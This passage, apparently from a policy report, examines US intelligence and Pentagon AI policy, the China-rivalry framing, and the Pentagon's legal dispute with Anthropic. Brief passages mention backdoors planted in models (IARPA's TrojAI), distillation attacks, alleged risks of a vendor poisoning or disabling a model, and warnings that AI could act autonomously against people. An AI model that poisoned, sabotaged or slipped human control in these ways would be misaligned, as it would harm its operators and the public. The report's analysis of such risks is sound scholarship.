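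Second, ODNI named Russia and China as adversaries that were "investing aggressively" in military and intelligence AI, and used this to explain why the agencies had to learn from private companies and compete harder for experts. It planned to start with shared data and computing, then buy commercial AI for narrow tasks, and only later pay for research into systems that could make sense of many kinds of information at once. In early examples given by OODA Loop, the NSA used AI to process human language, the geospatial agency used it to sort images for people to review, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, used it to find relevant items in large stores of data.

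Jack Shanahan, then in charge of Maven, had put more weight on China. In a 2018 military journal article, he and Weinbaum argued that the United States risked letting adversaries "steal the competitive advantage", and pointed to China's national AI strategy and the billions of dollars behind it. They also thought AI was well suited to combining huge data sets, which would be true whatever China did.

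Of the intelligence agencies, the CIA named China as its rival most directly. On October 7, 2021, it announced a China Mission Center "to address the global challenge posed by the People's Republic of China" (CIA, 2021). At the same time, it folded its centers for Iran and North Korea into regional groups. VOA Cambodia reported that the agency also created a Transnational and Technology Mission Center. PBS's *CIA creates working group on China as threats keep rising* reported that William Burns, the CIA's director, described China's government as "the most important geopolitical threat" of the century. The China center covers every aspect of the country, so it has a large stake in rivalry with China but not necessarily in AI. In 2023, CIA officials told Bloomberg about an agency chatbot that would help analysts search public information.

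General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced its AI Security Center in September 2023. He said America's advantage in AI "should not be taken for granted", and the Associated Press reported that he stressed the threat from China. The center's work would be mainly defensive, helping the military, its contractors and other operators of sensitive systems use AI securely and warning them how foreign spies might steal or corrupt it.

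The agencies' research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), is older than any of these bodies. ODNI created it in the mid-2000s to fund "high-risk, high-payoff" research, a description that does not mention China. Its first director was Lisa Porter, the official who told Congress in 2018 that the United States was ahead in AI. IARPA's TrojAI program researches ways to detect hidden flaws that an attacker has planted in an AI model. Such tools would protect any country's models and would be useful even without an AI race.

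### A published total and a secret share

The government publishes only two totals for its intelligence spending. In fiscal 2017, Congress provided $54.6 billion for the national intelligence program and $18.4 billion for military intelligence, or $73.0 billion in all. By fiscal 2024, the figures were $76.5 billion and $29.8 billion, or $106.3 billion in all. Combined spending rose about 46 percent in those seven years, although inflation accounts for more than half of the increase. The administration requested $115.5 billion for fiscal 2026.

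Some of the growth is due to China. Burns wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2024 that over two years the CIA had more than doubled the share of its budget devoted to China. He did not say what the share was, and much of the money presumably went to recruiting spies and training people in Mandarin.

The amount the intelligence agencies spend on AI is secret. *The AIM Initiative* says the agencies were investing only "a fraction" of what the Pentagon was. Bloomberg Government's broad count put the Pentagon's AI research at $4 billion in the 2020 budget request. If the agencies spent less than that, AI took up less than 5 percent of an intelligence budget of about $82 billion in fiscal 2019. The share has probably grown since, but outsiders cannot say by how much.

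Any claim that the agencies have a financial interest in an AI race with China is therefore hard to test. Critics cannot show that alarming reports about Chinese AI brought the agencies more money for AI, and the agencies cannot easily disprove it.

### China and AI in three threat assessments

The agencies publish an unclassified assessment of threats to the United States every year. Their descriptions of China's AI became more pointed between 2024 and 2026, and the dangers they saw in AI itself changed.

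The U.S. Intelligence Community's *2024 Annual Threat Assessment* listed AI as one of five technologies that China was prioritizing, alongside energy, biotechnology, quantum science and semiconductors. It reported that Chinese companies already led the world in voice and image recognition and in mass surveillance, and that the Chinese military was researching AI for guiding missiles and identifying targets. It also described dangers that did not depend on China, including deepfakes, computer viruses written by AI and new chemical weapons.

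A year later ODNI (2025) judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. It noted a boom in Chinese generative AI and said the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and support attacks on computer networks.

In a March 2026 report, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave AI its own section under "technological challenges". Analysts called China "the most capable competitor" and repeated that it aimed to overtake the United States by 2030. They also wrote that leadership in AI gave the United States a "first-mover advantage", which comes close to describing a race. But they did not say that one side had to win, and did not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence in the section.

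The same section warns that people must "maintain control of the machines". Analysts added that engineers should reduce the risks of autonomous AI before anyone deploys it widely. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, went a little further when she told the Senate of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people" (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). This is one of the clearest statements by a senior American intelligence official that AI systems could themselves be a threat. But Gabbard described a danger to Americans and did not suggest that China faced it too, so her statement is not shared-threat framing.

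Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found no meaningful mention in the assessment of AI's use in election interference, disinformation or the spread of autocracy, all much discussed at the 2024 hearing. It noted that Republicans and the Trump administration had dismantled efforts against misinformation over the previous two years. They had pressed social-media companies to stop moderating posts, made universities end monitoring programs and closed an office at the State Department. Foreign governments had not stopped using AI for these purposes, so politics is a likelier explanation for the omission than a change in the threat. If so, officials' priorities could presumably also lead them to exaggerate other dangers.

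In August 2025, criminals used an AI tool in an extortion scheme against hospitals and governments. Gabbard's opening statement blamed only "cyber actors", but Defense One's report described the scheme as "China-run".

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons not to

An intelligence agency might exaggerate threats for reasons other than money. An analyst will usually suffer more for missing a threat than for overstating one. Readers can also add pressure. In The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026), critics complained that the assessment underestimated America's adversaries, particularly by understating cyber risks and China's strategy toward Taiwan.

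Analysts also have professional reasons to avoid exaggeration. Their influence depends on whether presidents believe them, and a rival agency may expose a mistake. They use words such as "probably" and "almost certainly" to show how sure they are, and they sometimes publish their disagreements. In 2024, for example, they said which agencies thought Covid-19 had come from an infected animal and which suspected a laboratory.

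The best-known test of these habits is the "missile gap." In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates of the Soviet force than the Army and Navy did. In June 1961 the agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. By September they had studied photographs from the first spy satellites and reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had only a handful.

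Both sides can cite this history. Analysts corrected an error that had suited the military and the new president within months of getting better evidence. But the Air Force still argued for a higher number, and Kennedy had already asked Congress to speed up American missile programs. Good professional habits might not have been enough without the new photographs that led to the correction.

Anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese AI models, and satellites can photograph data centers. Secret military systems are harder to assess, and photographs can't show whether Chinese leaders want to race to superintelligence. The agencies' most important claim about China's intentions is that it wants to lead in AI by 2030, which is close to a goal China announced in 2017.

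Other passages also show restraint. The 2026 foreword warned against thinking that "every problem in the world directly threatens us". Analysts also wrote that America's lead in AI was "driving other global powers" to build competing AI industries. That point makes it harder to blame the competition on China, and an agency that only wanted to promote a threat would have left it out.

### From Biden's memorandum to Trump's

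President Biden gave the intelligence agencies their first set of instructions on frontier AI on October 24, 2024, in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a 2023 executive order had required the memorandum, which ran to nearly 40 pages. President Trump replaced it on June 5, 2026, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

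Neither president named China in the public text. Biden warned of "losing ground to strategic competitors", and Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Biden's memorandum had a classified annex and Trump ordered one, so either president may have been more specific in the classified text.

| Subject | Biden's instructions, 2024 | Trump's instructions, 2026 |
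|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The Pentagon and ODNI recommend changes to buying rules; agencies ban some uses of AI and take precautions with others | The Pentagon, ODNI and agencies with intelligence units revise their buying within 120 days to bring in new models quickly from several companies |
| Testing | Commerce leads voluntary safety tests of frontier models; the NSA tests for hacking and Energy for nuclear risks | The Pentagon, through the NSA, and ODNI write standard methods for testing national security AI |
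| Protecting American AI | ODNI lists weak points in the AI supply chain; a foreign investment committee considers access to AI secrets | The Pentagon, Energy, ODNI and the NSA form partnerships with willing companies |
| Spying on foreign AI | White House staff and ODNI review intelligence priorities to find foreign threats to American AI | ODNI gives priority to collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI |
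| Computing | The Pentagon, Energy and the intelligence agencies consider large-scale AI when they plan new facilities | White House officials plan secure AI computing centers and a test range with the Pentagon, Energy, ODNI and the NSA |
| Diplomacy | State writes a strategy for international AI rules, with guidance on engaging competitors | State writes a strategy for working with allies against foreign AI threats |

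The two presidents had similar aims for AI adoption but different emphases. Biden also wanted the agencies to use frontier models, and told them to speed up approvals. But he attached a framework that required each agency to list its high-impact uses of AI every year, assess their risks and create a board to oversee them. Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance", and told officials to write new rules within 90 days. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from governance to speed. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), officials attributed the faster pace to "surging demand" for AI within the agencies.

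In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz saw more continuity than change in the memo. He noted that both Biden and Trump had made human commanders responsible for how the military uses AI, but doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out such a policy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center was harsher, accusing the administration of paying only "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

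#### Testing

The change in testing matters more for the framing of frontier AI. Biden had told the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. The institute would test whether a model could help people hack computers or make biological and chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the building of other models with such abilities. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop quick, classified tests of how much a model could help an attacker break into computers. The Energy Department had to test a model for nuclear dangers within 30 days of receiving it.

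These tests were about dangers to the public, whoever built or used the model. They would have made sense if China did not exist.

Trump's instructions on testing concern the government's own AI. The NSA and ODNI had 120 days, or until early October 2026, to submit methods for checking that systems work and stay secure. Trump required AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and told agencies to prioritize research on those qualities. Making military models more controllable could reduce some of the risks Biden's tests were meant to find, but this work would not show whether a model sold to the public could help a terrorist.

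Nguyen and Horowitz describe this as bringing testing "in-house". Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thought the government was trying to build "the means to trust" a technology it could not make itself. Trump did not address the memorandum to the Commerce Department. The department may still test models under other authority, but the main instructions on testing for national security now go to the military and the spy agencies, which have more reason to see AI as a competition.

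#### Theft and copying

Biden and Trump both assumed that foreign governments would try to steal American AI. Biden was mainly concerned that spies, hackers and investors might obtain a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a copy. Trump was also concerned about "malicious distillation attacks". In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This can transfer much of the first model's ability without anyone stealing its weights.

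Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, ODNI and the NSA to help willing companies prevent this. They may share intelligence about threats, attack models in joint exercises to find weaknesses, help vet employees and make data centers more secure. The NSA works through its AI Security Center, which has become one of the main links between the spy agencies and the frontier companies.

This gives the center a clearer stake in frontier AI than any of the Pentagon's AI offices had at their founding. Its work becomes more important as American models become more valuable and foreign attempts to copy them increase. The NSA is also a customer for these models, and reportedly wanted to keep using Anthropic's during the Pentagon's dispute with the company. But protecting models from theft does not require the United States to build new ones faster, and someone who feared losing control of superintelligence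 would also want its weights kept safe.

### Laws for the intelligence agencies

Congress instructs the agencies through an intelligence authorization act, which it usually passes as part of the yearly defense act. The act for fiscal 2021 requires the annual threat assessment. The act for fiscal 2023 gave the Director of National Intelligence more responsibility for AI policies and standards across the agencies.

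In the act for fiscal 2026, passed in December 2025, Congress told the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft by rival states. Congress had started to give the center this role six months before Trump issued his instructions on company partnerships. Because Congress did so by law, a new president could not cancel the role as easily as Trump canceled Biden's memorandum.

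Nguyen wants Congress to go further and put the main parts of Trump's policy into the next defense and intelligence acts, including its ban on unlawful surveillance of Americans and money for independent testing. Such a law would make the safeguards more durable and give the agencies' AI work a firmer claim on future budgets.

### The order to collect on foreign AI

Trump's most important instruction to the intelligence agencies may be a sentence telling ODNI to give priority to collecting intelligence on foreign AI technologies, uses, "governance and policies that pose a threat" to American national security, economic security and "strategic competitiveness". The order covers everything from chips to finished applications.

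In 2019 the agencies had already called understanding foreign AI an intelligence priority. Biden later asked officials to improve their knowledge of foreign threats to American AI companies, but his public instruction was about protecting those companies from spies. Under Trump's order, a foreign model can be a target simply because it threatens America's competitive position. A cheap Chinese model that takes customers from American companies might qualify, even if no military uses it.

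The order could improve policy by giving officials better evidence of what Chinese leaders want. Officials who argue about whether China is racing to superintelligence have little public evidence to go on, and good intelligence on Chinese AI policy might help. Analysts might learn that Chinese officials fear losing control of AI, or would accept limits if the United States did. Either finding would support framing AI as a shared threat.

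The order's wording makes evidence of Chinese caution less likely to reach a president, however. Trump asked for intelligence on AI and policies that pose a threat, not a general account of what China is doing, and told the State Department to share the results with allies to address those threats. An analyst who finds evidence of caution can still report it, but the order assigns no one to look for it. Agencies also tend to find more of whatever they search for hardest. If the 2027 threat assessment contains much more about Chinese AI, that could mean China has made progress, or only that the agencies have assigned more people to watch it.

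## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove Claude from its own and its contractors' systems, while the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, argued that it needed one of Anthropic's newest models. This disagreement helps test whether the security agencies are a single constituency, because offices that cared mainly about beating China would presumably all want the best American models.

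### Two limits on use

Anthropic had always attached conditions to military use of Claude. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of them. The company's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

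These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what military users typed and had no technical means of stopping them. The Pentagon accepted the arrangement for about two years. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, one of four agreements worth up to $200 million each.

That fall the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI website. Officials told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required a version of this clause, "any lawful use", in the department's AI contracts. Under such a clause, the law sets the only limits and the supplier has no say over particular uses. In practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to judge whether a use is lawful.

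Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. The company thought that AI allowed surveillance "that existing law was not written to address", and that a promise to obey the law would therefore not protect Americans. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

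### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Using the Act would have implied that national defense required the products of a company he was also threatening to label too dangerous to use.

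Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and called the company "radical left" and "woke". Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The United States attacked Iran the following morning, reportedly with Claude still running in Maven Smart System.

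Hegseth based the formal designation on section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces, which lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems if "an adversary may sabotage" them, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Because he relied on two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it filed both suits on March 9. The table draws on Lin's order and on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

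| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the government's actions for the time being | April 8: refused to suspend the designation during an active war |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
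| Later step | Government's appeal of the March ruling was on hold until the Washington court ruled | October 13: Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin ruled that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers by ordinary means. The Washington judges rejected the retaliation claim and found the designation reasonable, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon could therefore still keep Anthropic out of military contracts under one law, even though it had lost under the other.

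Officials acted before the second ruling. In early September, after the department lost in San Francisco, Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). A week later, the department expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

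As of November 20, the full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought it probably would, because the full court had reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should control a model in a war

The Pentagon's main argument was about accountability. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case. AFPI accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

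As an example of what such a veto might involve, Michael told the courts that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits. That would be a serious problem for a commander under attack. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

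Two of the three Washington judges worried that no one can know much about how a model will behave in the future. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the September opinion, took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing and dissented from the ruling.

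Anthropic replied that it could not shut down or alter a model once the military had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before use. Lin found no evidence to the contrary. She also noted that the government had changed its argument. In mid-March Michael warned that the company might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, and government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's, so the only remaining question was whether they trusted the company.

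The Pentagon has good reason to avoid depending on a supplier that might refuse a request in wartime. That is a reason to end Anthropic's contract, and Anthropic had offered to make that easier. It does not explain why a company that makes aircraft parts should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth's order required. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

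Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members feared being treated like Anthropic. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Vincent (2026) reported in October that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the petition and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

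### How each side could use China

When Trump and Hegseth announced the measures, they described Anthropic as the opponent and did not mention China. Congress had written section 3252 out of concern about attacks on military networks, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". To use the law, officials had to fit an American company into a category meant mainly for foreign enemies, and Michael called Anthropic "a hostile party".

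Rivalry was still in the background of the Pentagon's demand. Hegseth introduced the "any lawful use" rule in the same memo where he called military AI a race. Michael mentioned "the threat environment" in an email asking Anthropic to trust the department's principle of all lawful uses. On this view, an American commander facing a well-armed rival cannot let a software company decide how to fight.

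The company's defenders could use the same rivalry to argue the opposite. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a *New York Times* report, says that some officials believe the United States leads China in AI by only about six months. When more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, people inside the administration replied, "What about China?" Anyone who fears that China will catch up has a reason to keep a leading American developer working with the military. A recently departed senior official told the newspaper that giving up Anthropic's Mythos model would have been "unilateral disarmament". Cameron Stanley of the CDAO later used the same phrase to argue against an AI slowdown.

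Some people who follow China closely took Anthropic's side in court. The signatories of one group brief in the Washington case included ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, and Michael Sobolik, who wrote a book on countering China. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed another. Anthropic's own objections in its talks with the Pentagon concerned Claude's reliability and Americans' rights, and did not depend on whether China had an AI program.

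### The NSA, the Air Force and Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, two weeks after the government told the San Francisco court that the company could not be trusted. The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic first offered it to selected organizations for defensive work. Ten days later, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it.

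The NSA may also have used Mythos for offensive cyber operations. In June, Ferreira (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report of such operations in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, and said that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The *New York Times* report in August described only tests of whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. The earlier account may have overstated the NSA's use of Mythos, or the later report's sources may have disclosed less.

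*Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the government, citing national security, imposed export controls that same month on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, and that Anthropic said it would disable both for all customers. Less than two weeks later, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the restrictions had reached the NSA too. The administration later lifted its ban on foreigners' access to Mythos.

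In mid-July, the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors in a letter to remove Anthropic's products from all the software they used for weapons and control systems by September 1, or risk losing all their Pentagon business. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), citing Breaking Defense, describes a notice from the Air Force Research Laboratory with the same deadline, which it says was earlier than the Pentagon's own.

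Within a month the contractors learned that they could ignore the letter for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*. The NSA had kept permission to use Anthropic's products despite the ban. Its senior officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos.

Graham Allison's rule that officials' positions depend on their offices fits this dispute better than it fit Cold War crises. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, so a model that excels at finding flaws is very useful to it. Hegseth and Michael were buying AI for three million people, most of whom could use another company's model. A Pentagon official told the *New York Times* that the department had recently put a version of Google's Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release, and other officials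 insisted that the ban had not deprived the military of the most advanced AI.

The security agencies therefore disagreed over suppliers, even though their officials agreed that the United States was in a race with China. Hegseth wanted suppliers that would accept his terms, while the NSA wanted Anthropic's model. Hegseth cared enough about control to blacklist Anthropic three days after praising its product. Trump made control a more general policy in June, when his memorandum on national security AI barred suppliers from disabling government systems.

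But Hegseth had three other leading suppliers, so he may have thought he was giving up little. The exception for the NSA suggests that officials cared less about control when they believed there was no good substitute.

### Motives that remain unclear

Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The written justification for the designation was a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael wrote the memo while he was negotiating with the company, although Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

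This is strong evidence that Michael did not expect sabotage, but weaker evidence of what he or Hegseth wanted. They may have hoped to discourage other suppliers from asking for limits. They may have resented Amodei's public criticism, or disliked the company's politics, as Trump's language suggests. Amodei told employees that the company was out of favor partly because it had not supported Trump and had backed AI regulation. Hegseth may also have sincerely feared that a supplier with strong moral views would one day refuse an order he considered vital. None of these motives depends on China, and he could have had several at once.

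The reason for the Air Force's reversal is also uncertain. The NSA's need for Mythos may have prompted it, but the letter concerned contractors' software for weapons and control systems, and the *New York Times* did not directly attribute the change to the NSA. Contractors may instead have told the Air Force that they could not find and replace every Anthropic product in six weeks.

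## Pentagon rules on responsible AI and talks with China

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon rejected the company's limits on military AI, but it has not rejected all limits. It has had its own rules for autonomous weapons since 2012, five years before Project Maven, and American officials have talked to China about the dangers of AI since 2024. Both suggest that security offices do more than promote rivalry.

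### The ethical principles of 2020

The Defense Innovation Board, the panel of outside advisers that had called for a central AI organization in 2016, proposed a set of ethical principles for military AI in 2019. Eric Schmidt still chaired the board. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles in February 2020 and asked the Joint AI Center to coordinate their use. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) reprints all five:

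- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgment and remain answerable for what AI does.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand how a system works and can audit its data and design.
- **Reliable:** each system has defined uses, and testing within those uses continues throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend.

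The requirement for an off switch addresses a limited form of the fear that people will lose control of AI. But none of the five principles gives an official the power to stop a project.

Esper presented the department's AI principles partly as American values and partly as a way to compete. When he announced them, he said the United States and its allies had to adopt AI faster to prevail on future battlefields. In 2022 the department turned the principles into a plan with 64 tasks, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. According to GAO's summary, the department reasoned that responsible AI creates trust, which overcomes "uncertainty and hesitancy" and so speeds up adoption.

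It is sensible to value safety for the trust it creates, because troops may refuse to use a tool they do not trust. But an official who values safety mainly for that trust has a reason to stop testing once troops will use the system, which may be well before it is safe.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. Kathleen Hicks approved the current version on January 25, 2023. It came from the Pentagon's policy office, not the CDAO, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Michael Horowitz had the job of updating the directive.

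Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets with no more input from a person after someone has switched it on. Most new weapons of this kind have to pass through several stages:

1. Before formal development, three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment. The weapon must also break off or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area.
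2. Engineers test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
3. Before troops receive the weapon, the policy chief and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. They look at the test results, the training and the legal review, and at whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.
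4. The service that owns the weapon monitors it in use. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

Unlike the ethical principles, the directive therefore gives several senior officials a veto, but it has large exceptions. Semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person chooses the targets, need no senior review. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, and the directive does not cover cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons.

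The directive also does not require a person to approve each attack. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander might exercise that judgment when deciding to launch the weapon. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This claim is misleading because the directive sets out how to approve weapons that can attack without further human input.

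Officials attributed the 2023 version of the directive to advances in technology, changes in the department's structure and a changed security environment, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). They did not present it as a response to China. The directive's stated aim is to reduce failures that lead to attacks commanders did not intend. Any army would want to prevent such failures, but officials did not present them as a danger to solve together with rivals.

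A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) said the policy would let the department field autonomous weapons safely and lawfully if it needed them. The spokesperson would not discuss reviews of particular weapons, so the department's public statements do not show whether reviewers have ever rejected one.

Some analysts think the directive covers too little. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, although the software directing many drones may soon choose targets itself. It proposes that the rules cover any such software. Under that proposal, the Maven Smart System might need a review if the Pentagon ever let it select and strike targets without a person.

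The same paper argues strongly for competition. It points out that Russia is already using a fully autonomous drone in Ukraine and compares being first to build the directing software to being first to build a nuclear weapon. Its proposal shows that people can see military AI as a race and still want a broader safety rule.

### The update ordered in June 2026

President Trump's June memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, its stated aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

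A week later, Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' control over the use of force. In the letter, he also warned of friendly fire and harm to civilians, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Horowitz was less worried, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He also said he had designed the 2023 version to adapt to new technology, which makes an urgent rewrite seem less necessary. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as an opportunity to tighten definitions, because people often use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "agentic" interchangeably.

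The 90 days ended on September 3. The Pentagon had not published a new version by early December, so the 2023 rules are apparently still in force. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the new version without releasing it.

Congress has taken more interest in the directive. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 includes a provision on notifying Congress when the Pentagon waives the directive's reviews, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The Senate's bill for fiscal 2027 would go further by writing some of the testing rules into law, making the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons, and forbidding the use of AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also require human judgment in planning attacks, but NOTUS notes that senators did not specify what that would involve.

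A law would last longer than a directive that a president can order the Pentagon to rewrite in 90 days. How long the rules last also matters to rivals. Patell and Guest point out that a promise can lose its credibility when the officials who made it leave, or when their aims change as their country grows more powerful.

### The political declaration of 2023

Three weeks after Hicks approved the directive, the State Department presented the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at a conference in The Hague. The department's arms control officials led the effort, and the Pentagon's policy office supported it. The final text was published in November 2023. Governments that endorse it promise legal reviews, senior oversight of the most dangerous uses, training, testing and the ability to switch systems off. Much of this follows the Pentagon's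 principles, including the requirement that AI have "explicit, well-defined uses".

American officials presented the declaration as common standards that any country could adopt. Of the Pentagon's three main statements on responsible AI, it came closest to treating safety as a shared interest. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. It is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections.

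The declaration also suited the United States. The Congressional Research Service notes that campaign groups were asking for international regulation of autonomous weapons or a ban on them. The declaration gave governments an alternative that required the American military to do little beyond what its own rules already required. Persuading other armies to test their weapons would still make accidents less likely, even if the declaration could be called self-serving.

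The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The November version left this out, but a year later President Biden reached an understanding with China on the same point.

### What the United States and China have put in writing

Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Four later contacts produced very little joint text.

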